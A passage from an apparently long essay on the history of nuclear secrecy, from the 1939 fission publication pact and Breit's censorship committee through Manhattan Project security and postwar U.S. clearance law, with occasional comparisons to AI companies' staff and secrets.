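The outcome looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one group's refusal defeated an agreement the others had accepted. If each group had a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication beneficial, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one would publish would be 29% with two groups and about 65% with six.

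However, misjudging the harm explains only part of what happened. The French thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They pictured a device containing tons of natural uranium, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235. But Fermi and Bohr were also sceptical, and both went along with delaying publication, so Joliot's estimate of the danger doesn't explain why he refused.

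Joliot differed from them mainly in what he expected other people to do. In the model, publication has a fixed value that each holder tries to estimate, but in 1939 its value depended on what the other laboratories did. If one of them was going to publish within weeks anyway, the French team would protect nothing by staying silent and would lose its priority. Game theorists call this an *assurance problem*, in which each party is willing to cooperate if it is confident that the rest will. Joliot's demand that the pact cover every laboratory fits that description well. The desire for priority made the problem worse, because it gave the French something to gain by publishing even if everyone else kept quiet.

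Better evidence that the other physicists would withhold their results might therefore have made more difference than better information about bombs. Weart suggests that the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. It is also not obvious that publication did more harm than good, as the curse requires. Publication prompted work in Britain as well as in Germany, and Germany never built a bomb.

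### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists mostly continued. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists whose reputations would suffer if they didn't publish. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral replied that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

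Private appeals now worked better than they had the year before. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Fermi and Anderson had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard implied that an official system of secrecy was coming, and Turner agreed to wait.

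But Szilard could only appeal to people whose work he knew about. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on neptunium, the element that forms on the way to plutonium. The letter described the essential first step of Turner's process, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Unlike Joliot, who had weighed the danger and decided to publish, McMillan and Abelson had not seen their work's connection to fission.

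Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then set up a system for reviewing papers before publication. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he proposed censorship at a meeting of its research council that spring. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes the procedure. An editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of a wider committee that covered every field of possible military interest. Breit circulated it to a subcommittee on uranium, whose members included Pegram, Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editor the subcommittee's decision. Breit expected to publish withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would receive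 credit.

The group vetted people informally. Breit recalled in an interview with Weart, *Gregory Breit* (1975), that he consulted people he trusted, although no official had cleared them. Prejudice against Szilard kept him off the list, and someone senior feared that the physicist Hans Bethe was unreliable. Breit's subcommittee was nominally about isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium.

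Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate, while Szilard had to reach each author before publication. Nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. Reviewers who knew of Turner's idea could recognize the importance of a paper like McMillan and Abelson's even if its authors did not. An author could also be fairly confident that the committee would hold back competing American papers, an assurance Joliot had lacked.

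Still, the 1939 plan had also relied on journals and protected physicists' claims to priority, and Tate had known about it. By June 1940 the German army was defeating France, and the main European rivals had already stopped publishing, so an American who delayed publication was less likely to lose credit for a discovery to someone abroad. The request also came from a committee of a national scientific body. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure only six months earlier. The editors' control of publication made secrecy practical, but the war probably did more to make physicists accept it.

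Smyth called the arrangement very successful and congratulated the scientists on their complete cooperation. He also reported that war work soon absorbed most physicists, which reduced the number of papers sent to the committee almost to nothing. The system therefore never had to hold back a large volume of research for years. Wilson (2021) notes in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that the system rapidly gave way to the formal secrecy of the army-run Manhattan Project.

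### What the silence hid and what it revealed

The measurement of carbon's neutron absorption may have been the most valuable result the physicists withheld. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. German physicists later made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

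That judgement depends on an error in the German measurements that Fermi and Anderson could not have foreseen. If those measurements had been right, American silence would have gained little. The silence also kept the American result on carbon from friendly scientists. The French physicists who escaped to England were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely moderator.

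The plutonium discovery stayed out of the journals for longer. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) reached the *Physical Review* on 28 January 1941, but according to a note published with it, the scientists voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war. Bernstein, in *Secrets*, quotes a similar note on a companion paper, which adds that the authors had cut parts of the text to meet the declassification rules. They received public credit, as Breit had intended, after more than five years.

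The censorship was easy to notice. TIME reported that the National Academy and its research council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little new material that it appeared once a month instead of twice. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded in 1942 that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. The Nuclear Museum also records letters from Flerov that year to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

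Flerov had a personal reason to look, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Ptak, a science bookseller, writes that the paper disappeared from public view even though it was of great interest to nuclear physicists.

Soviet scientists could infer from the missing articles that other countries took the bomb seriously, but they did not learn the underlying physics that way. Maslov (1941) had already argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235, citing recent papers that had mostly appeared abroad. Flerov's inference also did not revive the Soviet programme by itself. According to Scientific Russia, the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West was working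 on a nuclear project.

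## Secrecy in the Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

Breit's committee had needed the cooperation of only a few editors and of physicists who mostly knew one another, but building a bomb required factories and a workforce far too large to rely on personal trust. The US Army took over the work in 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command of what became known as the Manhattan Project that September. The scientific leaders had wanted the Army in charge partly because they thought it could best enforce secrecy, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, part of a government history of American counterintelligence. Groves had to employ hundreds of thousands of people on a weapon while telling almost none of them what it was.

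### Half a million workers

The best workforce figures come from a once-secret official personnel report, which the historian Wellerstein (2013) used to reconstruct the totals in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. Turnover was so high that they made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, though this may count people twice if they quit and came back. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand employees at most.

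According to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that no more than a few dozen people in the country knew the project's full meaning, and that perhaps a thousand knew it involved atoms. A few dozen is probably too low. The physicist Robert Serber explained the principles of the bomb to between 30 and 50 newcomers at Los Alamos in April 1943, soon after the laboratory opened. In July 1945, 70 people at one laboratory in Chicago signed a petition about how the government should use the bomb. At least several hundred people, and perhaps a few thousand, knew the project's purpose, and fewer knew the bomb's design. Even 4,000 would be less than one per cent of everyone who worked on the project.

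### Vetting in a hurry

The FBI checked each worker for a criminal record or ties to Axis sympathizers, a process that could take several weeks, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). In the project's early days, investigators vetted about 400,000 prospective employees. Most checks can't have gone very deep at that volume, though the museum calls them rigorous. Wellerstein notes that by 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month for name checks. The project's own investigators looked further when a routine check turned up something worrying or too little information, as often happened with scientists who had recently arrived from abroad.

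The Army could clear someone despite an unfavorable security report. Groves later wrote that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that speed was paramount. He chose J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos although Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had been Communists. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Pash recommended warning him and assigning him bodyguards who would also watch him. The next month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared regardless of what the files contained, because he considered him essential.

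That August Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had acted as a go-between for Soviet representatives, but he refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. No convincing evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer spied, so Groves probably judged him correctly. But Groves acknowledged after the war that an officer responsible only for security would have turned Oppenheimer down.

### Fences, badges and censors

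Groves's organization put its main sites at Los Alamos, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Hanford in Washington State, partly because all three were remote. Military police guarded the gates day and night, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Inside Los Alamos, coloured badges showed how much each person was allowed to learn. The table follows Bernstein, who took the scheme from Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy.

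| Badge | Typical holders | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| White | Scientists and senior engineers | Secret technical information that their work required |
| Red | Technicians and secretaries | Sometimes a great deal about their own job, but nothing beyond it |
| Blue | Clerks and warehouse staff | Schedules, rosters and names, but nothing technical |
| Yellow | Guards | Nothing classified, although they could enter the technical areas |

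The project's officials also controlled what people wrote. They gave code names to sites, materials and the better-known scientists. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, was A. H. Comas. Censors at Los Alamos read all incoming and outgoing mail and removed details of the site's location and work. When Richard Feynman, a theoretical physicist, sent his wife puzzles in code, security officers questioned him and asked him to stop.

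The project also depended on newspapers to keep its secret, and its staff eventually monitored some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for stray references. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary code for the wartime press, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, cyclotrons and related subjects. Groves had feared that the request might do more harm than good, presumably because every editor in the country would learn from it which words mattered. The censors also persuaded him to let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print harmless local news, since complete silence about such large building sites would attract attention, just as the silence of the physics journals had led Flerov to infer that secret work was under way.

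The voluntary press code did not prevent every disclosure. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and wire services picked up the story before the censors had it withdrawn. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, another press report gave the name and location of a secret city and identified Oppenheimer as its director.

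### What compartmentalization cost

Groves considered compartmentalization "the very heart of security". His staff applied the need-to-know rule by putting employees in small teams and forbidding them to discuss their work with other teams. They divided plant blueprints so that no one person saw much of the whole, and had managers buy raw materials from several suppliers so that no supplier could guess the purpose. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium isotopes, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product.

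Groves applied the rule to Congress as well. The project at first used money the War Department already had, but it needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year. Senior officials therefore briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June, and these seven got the money approved without telling most of their colleagues what it was for. In February 1945, Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, refused to accept this arrangement and demanded to inspect the plants. He agreed not to object on the House floor after War Department officials promised him a visit.

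Scientists complained more about compartmentalization than about any other security measure. Szilard, who had worked at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because nobody had put together the facts showing that factories could produce enough uranium-235. His example seems to date from before Groves took charge, and he had long quarrelled with the Army, so the figure deserves some caution. But James Franck, a Chicago physicist who accepted that the Army had needed to be strict, also thought the policy had wasted talent and time. Groves, by contrast, thought people worked better when they could not satisfy their curiosity about other people's problems.

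The dispute was sharpest at Los Alamos, where designing the bomb required physicists, chemists and explosives experts to solve problems together. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium, where anyone with a white badge could hear about the laboratory's progress and main difficulties. Groves regarded it as a security risk but allowed it to continue. He kept much tighter control over exchanges with other sites. In June 1943 he, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share and who could share it. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, resigned after about a month at Los Alamos because he found the restrictions intolerable.

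Groves could accept the risk of the colloquium partly because guards and mail censors cut Los Alamos off from the outside world. But those barriers protected the secret only while everyone inside was loyal. Oppenheimer helped the scientists work faster by easing compartmentalization, but he also increased the number of people who could give away a large part of the design.

### Loose talk and suspected spies

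The Army created a counterintelligence detachment for the project, with branch offices in 11 places from New York to California. In 1943 Groves had some of its agents take undercover jobs in offices, laboratories and plants, where they watched employees and set up listening posts. Other agents followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers.

These agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks of secret information, about 100 cases of suspected espionage, and about 200 of suspected sabotage. The figures come from the project's official history, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) describes the 100 espionage cases as confirmed, but the official history calls them suspected. The sabotage cases were also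 only suspected, and investigators never traced any of them to an enemy agent.

Most of the 1,500 leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the destructive energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Investigators usually reprimanded employees who had leaked information and warned them about the Espionage Act. LIFE reported that workers at Oak Ridge were threatened with ten years in prison or a $10,000 fine, but the official history attributes their silence mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

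Even assuming a constant workforce of 125,000 over three years, the 1,500 cases amount to four per thousand workers a year, about a thousand times Grimes's lowest estimate of the chance that a person gives a secret away. In Grimes's model, a single leak exposes the whole secret. In the Manhattan Project it rarely did, because compartmentalization meant that most people knew only a fragment.

When the Army suspected espionage, it could do much more than reprimand people. In early 1943 investigators found that Communists at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and where possible the Army drafted them into harmless posts so it could keep watching them. In 1944 the Chicago laboratory dismissed several employees after the FBI discovered that a Soviet agent had approached them.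 One was a reserve officer whom the Army had called up and sent to northern Canada. Agents found secret papers in his baggage, confiscated them and had him transferred to the Pacific.

Both groups of suspects had contacts whom the authorities were already watching or soon identified. Investigators had been following Soviet espionage at Berkeley since February 1943, so the New York Times's description of a huge blind spot about the Soviet Union's intention to steal the project's secrets seems too strong. But investigators did not find the spies inside Los Alamos during the war.

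### How three spies reached Los Alamos

No German or Japanese spy penetrated the project, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's office of scientific information. Soviet intelligence did better because many Americans, Britons and European refugees sympathized with the Soviet cause. At least three of these sympathizers worked at Los Alamos, and each got in through a different weakness in the vetting.

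Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, had received reports about his politics but let him begin secret atomic research in 1941, when Britain was short of theoretical physicists. He became a British subject the next year. In late 1943 he went to the United States with a team of British scientists. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the team and did not fully investigate Fuchs. He was already a spy when he arrived, having begun passing secrets to the Soviets in Britain in 1941, although the National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery to June 1945.

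Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old physics student at Harvard when Los Alamos, which urgently needed physicists, hired him. A background check could reveal little about someone with almost no adult history, and it could not have uncovered a plan to spy because Hall had not yet decided to do so. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he contacted Soviet representatives on his own initiative. He later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

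The Army drafted David Greenglass, a machinist who had belonged to the Young Communist League, and assigned him to a unit of skilled soldiers it had created to ease the project's labour shortage. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944. At the trial of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, he testified that he had learned he was working on an atomic bomb only when his wife visited and told him. She had heard it from Rosenberg. Compartmentalization had kept the purpose of the work from Greenglass, but it could not prevent someone outside the project from telling him.

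If Los Alamos had about 2,000 people and at least three of them spied over roughly two years, the rate was a little under one spy per thousand people a year. This rate counts covert leaks, which Grimes's public scandals leave out, and it is nearly 200 times his lowest estimate. The figure is rough and comes from a laboratory that Soviet intelligence particularly wanted to penetrate. But it suggests that even at a remote and heavily guarded site, officials could not safely assume that all the scientists were loyal.

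### Leaving and objecting

Groves had little power to keep ordinary workers. Turnover among Hanford construction workers averaged 20% a month, and three workers resigned for every one dismissed, according to Wellerstein. About one in seven of those who resigned had found another job. Turnover among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants was 6.6% a month. A carpenter who left posed little risk to secrecy because he had never known much about the project. Younger scientists had a stronger reason to stay because the government had deferred their military service so that they could do this work.

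Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the same British team as Fuchs. He had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he asked to leave in late 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up on building one. In a 1985 account, he recalled that security officers had a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, and they let him return to Britain. He agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving and said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The officers had suspected Rotblat, who openly asked to leave, but not Fuchs, who stayed at Los Alamos. Once Rotblat was in Britain, the Americans depended on his word and on British law to keep him silent.

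Szilard stayed, and in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had first made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. Szilard also sent copies to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer opposed circulating the petition there. Szilard submitted it through official channels to respect the secrecy rules, and Groves held it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the Army classified it, and it stayed secret for more than a decade, although it contained no technical information about the bomb.

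None of the 70 signers went to the press before the bombing of Hiroshima. By the logic of the unilateralist's curse, a group that large with a serious moral objection would be quite likely to include someone who acted alone. But in July 1945 a scientist could not warn the public alone. He would have needed an editor willing to ignore the wartime censorship code, and he would have risked prison. Many signers probably also felt loyal to their country and their colleagues. Hall needed only one willing listener, so he could pass the secret to a foreign government more easily than a Chicago physicist could have told the American public.

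### The Smyth Report

The government itself made much of the secret public. Before the first bomb test, Groves had asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write what is now called the Smyth Report. According to Bernstein, Groves did so because he needed to explain how he had spent so much money. The War Department released the report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

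Smyth described the laboratories, the production plants and the basic physics of fission and chain reactions. He wrote a good deal about producing plutonium but did not mention implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Critics complained that he had given away the secret of the bomb, but Bernstein thinks he mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the necessary materials. Wellerstein, quoted by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, makes the related point that official accounts concentrated on administration and basic physics, which drew attention away from the chemists, metallurgists and engineers whose methods were harder to reproduce.

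The report also set limits on what the project's scientists could discuss. In a foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed anything beyond the official releases could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Little more than six months after Hiroshima, Time reported that almost all the scientists had left the project, which put them beyond the reach of his guards and mail censors.

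## The American clearance system for nuclear weapons since 1946

After the war the government could still prosecute the Manhattan Project's former scientists under the Espionage Act of 1917, but Congress doubted that this was enough. In early 1946, news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada added to the doubt. The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August that year. It moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created permanent controls on nuclear information, which the Department of Energy now administers.

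### Information that is secret from birth

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have restricted technical information but not basic science. Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the two proved too hard to separate, so Congress controlled nearly all information about atomic energy and called it Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the first law, defines the term as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

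Specialists call Restricted Data *born classified* because, unlike other kinds of secret, it is protected without an official having to decide that it needs protection. The reasoning was that a discovery about atomic energy might be too dangerous to leave uncontrolled while officials assessed it. Quist points out that a private person without a clearance could work out a fact about weapons and then have no right to possess it. The Act does not forbid the work, but it forbids the author to pass the result to anyone without authorization.

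The government has gone to court only once to enforce the Act against a private party who refused to comply, in the *Progressive* case of 1979. Officials have more often relied on requests. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

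The penalties are in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on or acquiring Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Anyone | Life in prison |
| Passing it on with reason to believe that it will have either effect | Anyone | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
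| Knowingly passing it to a person without authorization | Present and former government staff, contractors and licensees, and their employees | A $12,500 fine |

Until 1969 a court could impose the death penalty for the most serious of these offences. The law is harder to apply to a physicist who publishes a weapon design because he thinks the public should have it, since he does not intend to injure his country. But foreign governments read American publications, so a prosecutor could argue that he had reason to believe one of them would benefit. The $12,500 fine requires no proof of the likely effect, but it covers only people who have worked inside the system. For most of them, losing their clearance would be much worse than the fine.

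### One employee's path

Suppose Los Alamos wants to hire a physicist to design warheads. She must normally be a US citizen, a rule that would exclude many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies. She can't apply for a clearance on her own, so the laboratory sponsors her application. She fills in a long questionnaire about her jobs, relatives abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check her answers against records and interview people who know her.

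The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016) sets out how the department decides who gets a clearance. The applicant must answer relevant questions fully and truthfully. If she refuses, officials can stop processing her case. They apply national guidelines that list 13 areas of concern, including foreign influence, money problems, alcohol and past carelessness with protected information. If they find something unfavourable, they consider how serious and recent it was, how old she was at the time, and whether anyone could use it to put pressure on her. If they find nothing, she gets the clearance. Officials must resolve any remaining doubt against her, "in favor of the national security".

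The director of the Defense Department's hearings office told an advisory committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). His office doesn't handle Energy Department cases, but if the rate there is similar, screening can remove only a small part of the risk. Even if the rejected 2% were ten times as likely to leak as everyone else, excluding them would prevent only about 17% of leaks. The 98% figure doesn't account for people who never apply because they expect to fail. Still, most of the system's effect on leaks probably comes from how it treats people after they are cleared.

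A physicist could wait most of a year for a clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) gives the department's figures, and the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers the whole government. Defense contractors wait longest for a first clearance.

| Group and period | Top Secret or Q | Secret or L | Source |
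|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, January to March 2025 | 239 days for a reinvestigation | 96 days for a first clearance | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, fastest 90% of first clearances, October to December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Defense Department contractor staff, first clearances, 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |

These numbers are approximate. GAO found inaccuracies in clearance statistics for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, including data on the Department of Energy. Investigations at the level that includes Top Secret took 60 days by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, down from 157, according to a later report by the Performance Accountability Council. For defense contractors, the investigation now takes 97 days and the decision takes 126. In data from only about half of agencies, about 80% of people whom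 the government is vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, but this does not by itself give them access to warhead designs.

The need-to-know rule still applies once the physicist has her Q clearance, and the department keeps checking on her. It used to reinvestigate everyone on a fixed schedule. Now it relies on *continuous vetting*, in which it can review a person's background at any time, using automated record checks. It opens a full reinvestigation only when it can't resolve an alert or something the employee has reported about herself. Reinvestigations probably take so long because only the difficult cases get one.

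Some posts require further checks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), people who handle nuclear explosives, or who have access to the most sensitive quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium, must have a Q clearance and renew their certification every year. Each year a supervisor reviews their behaviour, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, and security officials re-examine their file. Certified staff also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must report any sign that a certified colleague has become unreliable, which can include money trouble or unusual stress. The Department of Energy explained when it created the programme that managers take anyone whose behaviour raises a doubt off the work while they investigate.

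The programme mainly covers people who have access to weapons and materials, or who know the weak points in a shipment's protection. It may not cover a designer who never goes near a warhead, unless managers decide that someone in that post could do comparable damage. This focus seems reasonable, because one person could steal plutonium or sabotage a bomb in an afternoon, but it means that the most intrusive monitoring protects objects more than ideas. An AI company that monitored only the people with access to its model weights would similarly miss staff who know its algorithmic insights but cannot access the weights.

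### Publishing and leaving

The physicist may publish, but a classification reviewer must first check anything she writes on a subject that could be secret. This *prepublication review* still applies after she leaves. Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb as a young man in the early 1950s, sent the department the manuscript of a memoir some sixty years later. Officials asked him to cut about a tenth of the text. Ford believed the material was already public, refused most of the cuts and published the book in 2015. The government took no public action against him. Review therefore depends a good deal on authors' willingness to accept the reviewers' decisions, particularly when they are retired and no longer need a clearance.

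The duty of secrecy has no end date. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who left Los Alamos in 1988, offered two decades later to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons. He thought the American government had wrongly rejected his ideas about laser fusion. The supposed Venezuelan official he dealt with was an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty in 2013, and a judge later sentenced him to five years in prison. No company could have done much about a former employee with a grudge after that long, and it would have had no undercover agents to investigate him.

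### Losing a clearance

If the department receives serious unfavourable information about the physicist, a security official may recommend suspending her clearance, and a manager then has two working days to decide. During a suspension, she can't see classified material or enter secure areas without an escort. The department notifies her employer and any other agency where she is known to hold a clearance, so she can't quietly move to another part of the government. She then receives a letter setting out the concerns and has 20 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where she may bring witnesses and a lawyer at her own expense. If she doesn't ask for a hearing, a manager decides the case using the existing file.

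An accountant who lost a clearance could do much the same work at a bank, but a warhead designer would have no lawful competitor to join, and offering her skills to a foreign government could be a crime. She could teach physics or write software, but many years of specialized experience would lose most of their value. The threat of losing her clearance therefore gives the government power over her long before anyone considers prosecution. An AI company can also dismiss an engineer for carelessness with secrets, but a competitor may hire him the next month, perhaps at a higher salary.

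J. Robert Oppenheimer is the best-known person to lose a clearance. After the war he chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee, and in 1947 the AEC reviewed his file and let him keep his clearance. In 1949 he and his committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, a former senior congressional aide on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Oppenheimer he could resign as a consultant or face a hearing, and Oppenheimer chose the hearing.

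Oppenheimer's security hearing lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954 and resembled a trial but lacked a trial's protections. The three board members had read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw. The FBI was tapping his telephone and told Strauss what he said to his lawyers. His chief lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. Much of the evidence was old. The AEC's counsel concentrated on the story Oppenheimer had told Boris Pash in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, and Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied. Edward Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands.

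The board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The AEC's commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, one day before his consulting contract was due to expire. They relied mainly on his character and associations. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the author of the Smyth Report, dissented.

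Groves had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 because he thought the bomb could not be finished without him. At the hearing, Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the standards of 1954. The facts about Oppenheimer's past had changed little, but the AEC no longer needed him as the Army had, and the law now required officials to consider whether he might endanger security. A rule that resolves every doubt against the individual gives officials wide discretion. They used it against an adviser whose policy advice they disliked, and other advisers could infer that dissent might put their own clearances at risk.

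Oppenheimer kept his living because he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but a working weapons designer would have lost far more. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision, saying the AEC had broken its own rules. Today's hearing rules are fairer, at least as written, and the Department of Energy must tell the person under review as much about the concerns as national security permits. Anyone who believes a suspension was retaliation for whistleblowing can also complain to the department's inspector general.

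### Clearances for private industry

Before 1954, private companies could generally see Restricted Data only if they needed it for defence work. From 1951 the AEC let some of them join study groups on nuclear power, and it had set up 18 groups by the end of 1954. Congress wanted industry to build commercial reactors, which companies could hardly do without access to the secret research. But the 1954 Act did not expressly provide for sharing Restricted Data for commercial purposes, so the AEC used its administrative powers to create *access permits* in April 1955. A company with a permit could obtain Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy for its own business. Its employees still needed clearances, and the AEC introduced the L clearance for those who would see only less sensitive information.

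The government thus extended its system to people who worked for profit and had no government contract. The companies had good reason to accept, because the AEC held the knowledge they wanted and could set the terms. An AI company's staff already know its most valuable secrets, so a government that offered them clearances would be asking them to accept restrictions on what they already know. The AEC also reduced what it kept secret. The 1946 Act had allowed declassification only if publication would not harm national security. The 1954 Act allowed it if there was no "undue risk", and the government then released a large amount of information about atomic energy. This loosening of secrecy contributed as much to the growth of civil nuclear power as the wider clearances did.

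The permits did not give companies a lasting right to do sensitive research. In the 1960s four companies used theirs to study gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. The AEC asked all four companies to stop, and they did. Quist doesn't explain why they complied, but a company that depended on the AEC for permits and information would have had little to gain by refusing.

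On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified privately produced research on SILEX, a process that uses lasers to separate uranium isotopes. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed the process and licensed it to USEC, an American enrichment company. The information was arguably Restricted Data from the start, but a 1998 regulation requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to confirm this personally in writing when the information comes from a private source. This was the first use of that procedure. The Federation of American Scientists calls the underlying power "constitutionally questionable", since it restricts what people may say about their own discoveries.

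Commercial work continued after classification. Other companies took up the process, and in 2012 American regulators licensed a plant in North Carolina to use it, but the developers never built it. The United States could protect Australian research because the two governments had signed an agreement about it in 1999 and because the company wanted American partners. A developer in a country without such an agreement, and with no interest in the American market, could have ignored the Secretary's decision.

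### Too many secrets

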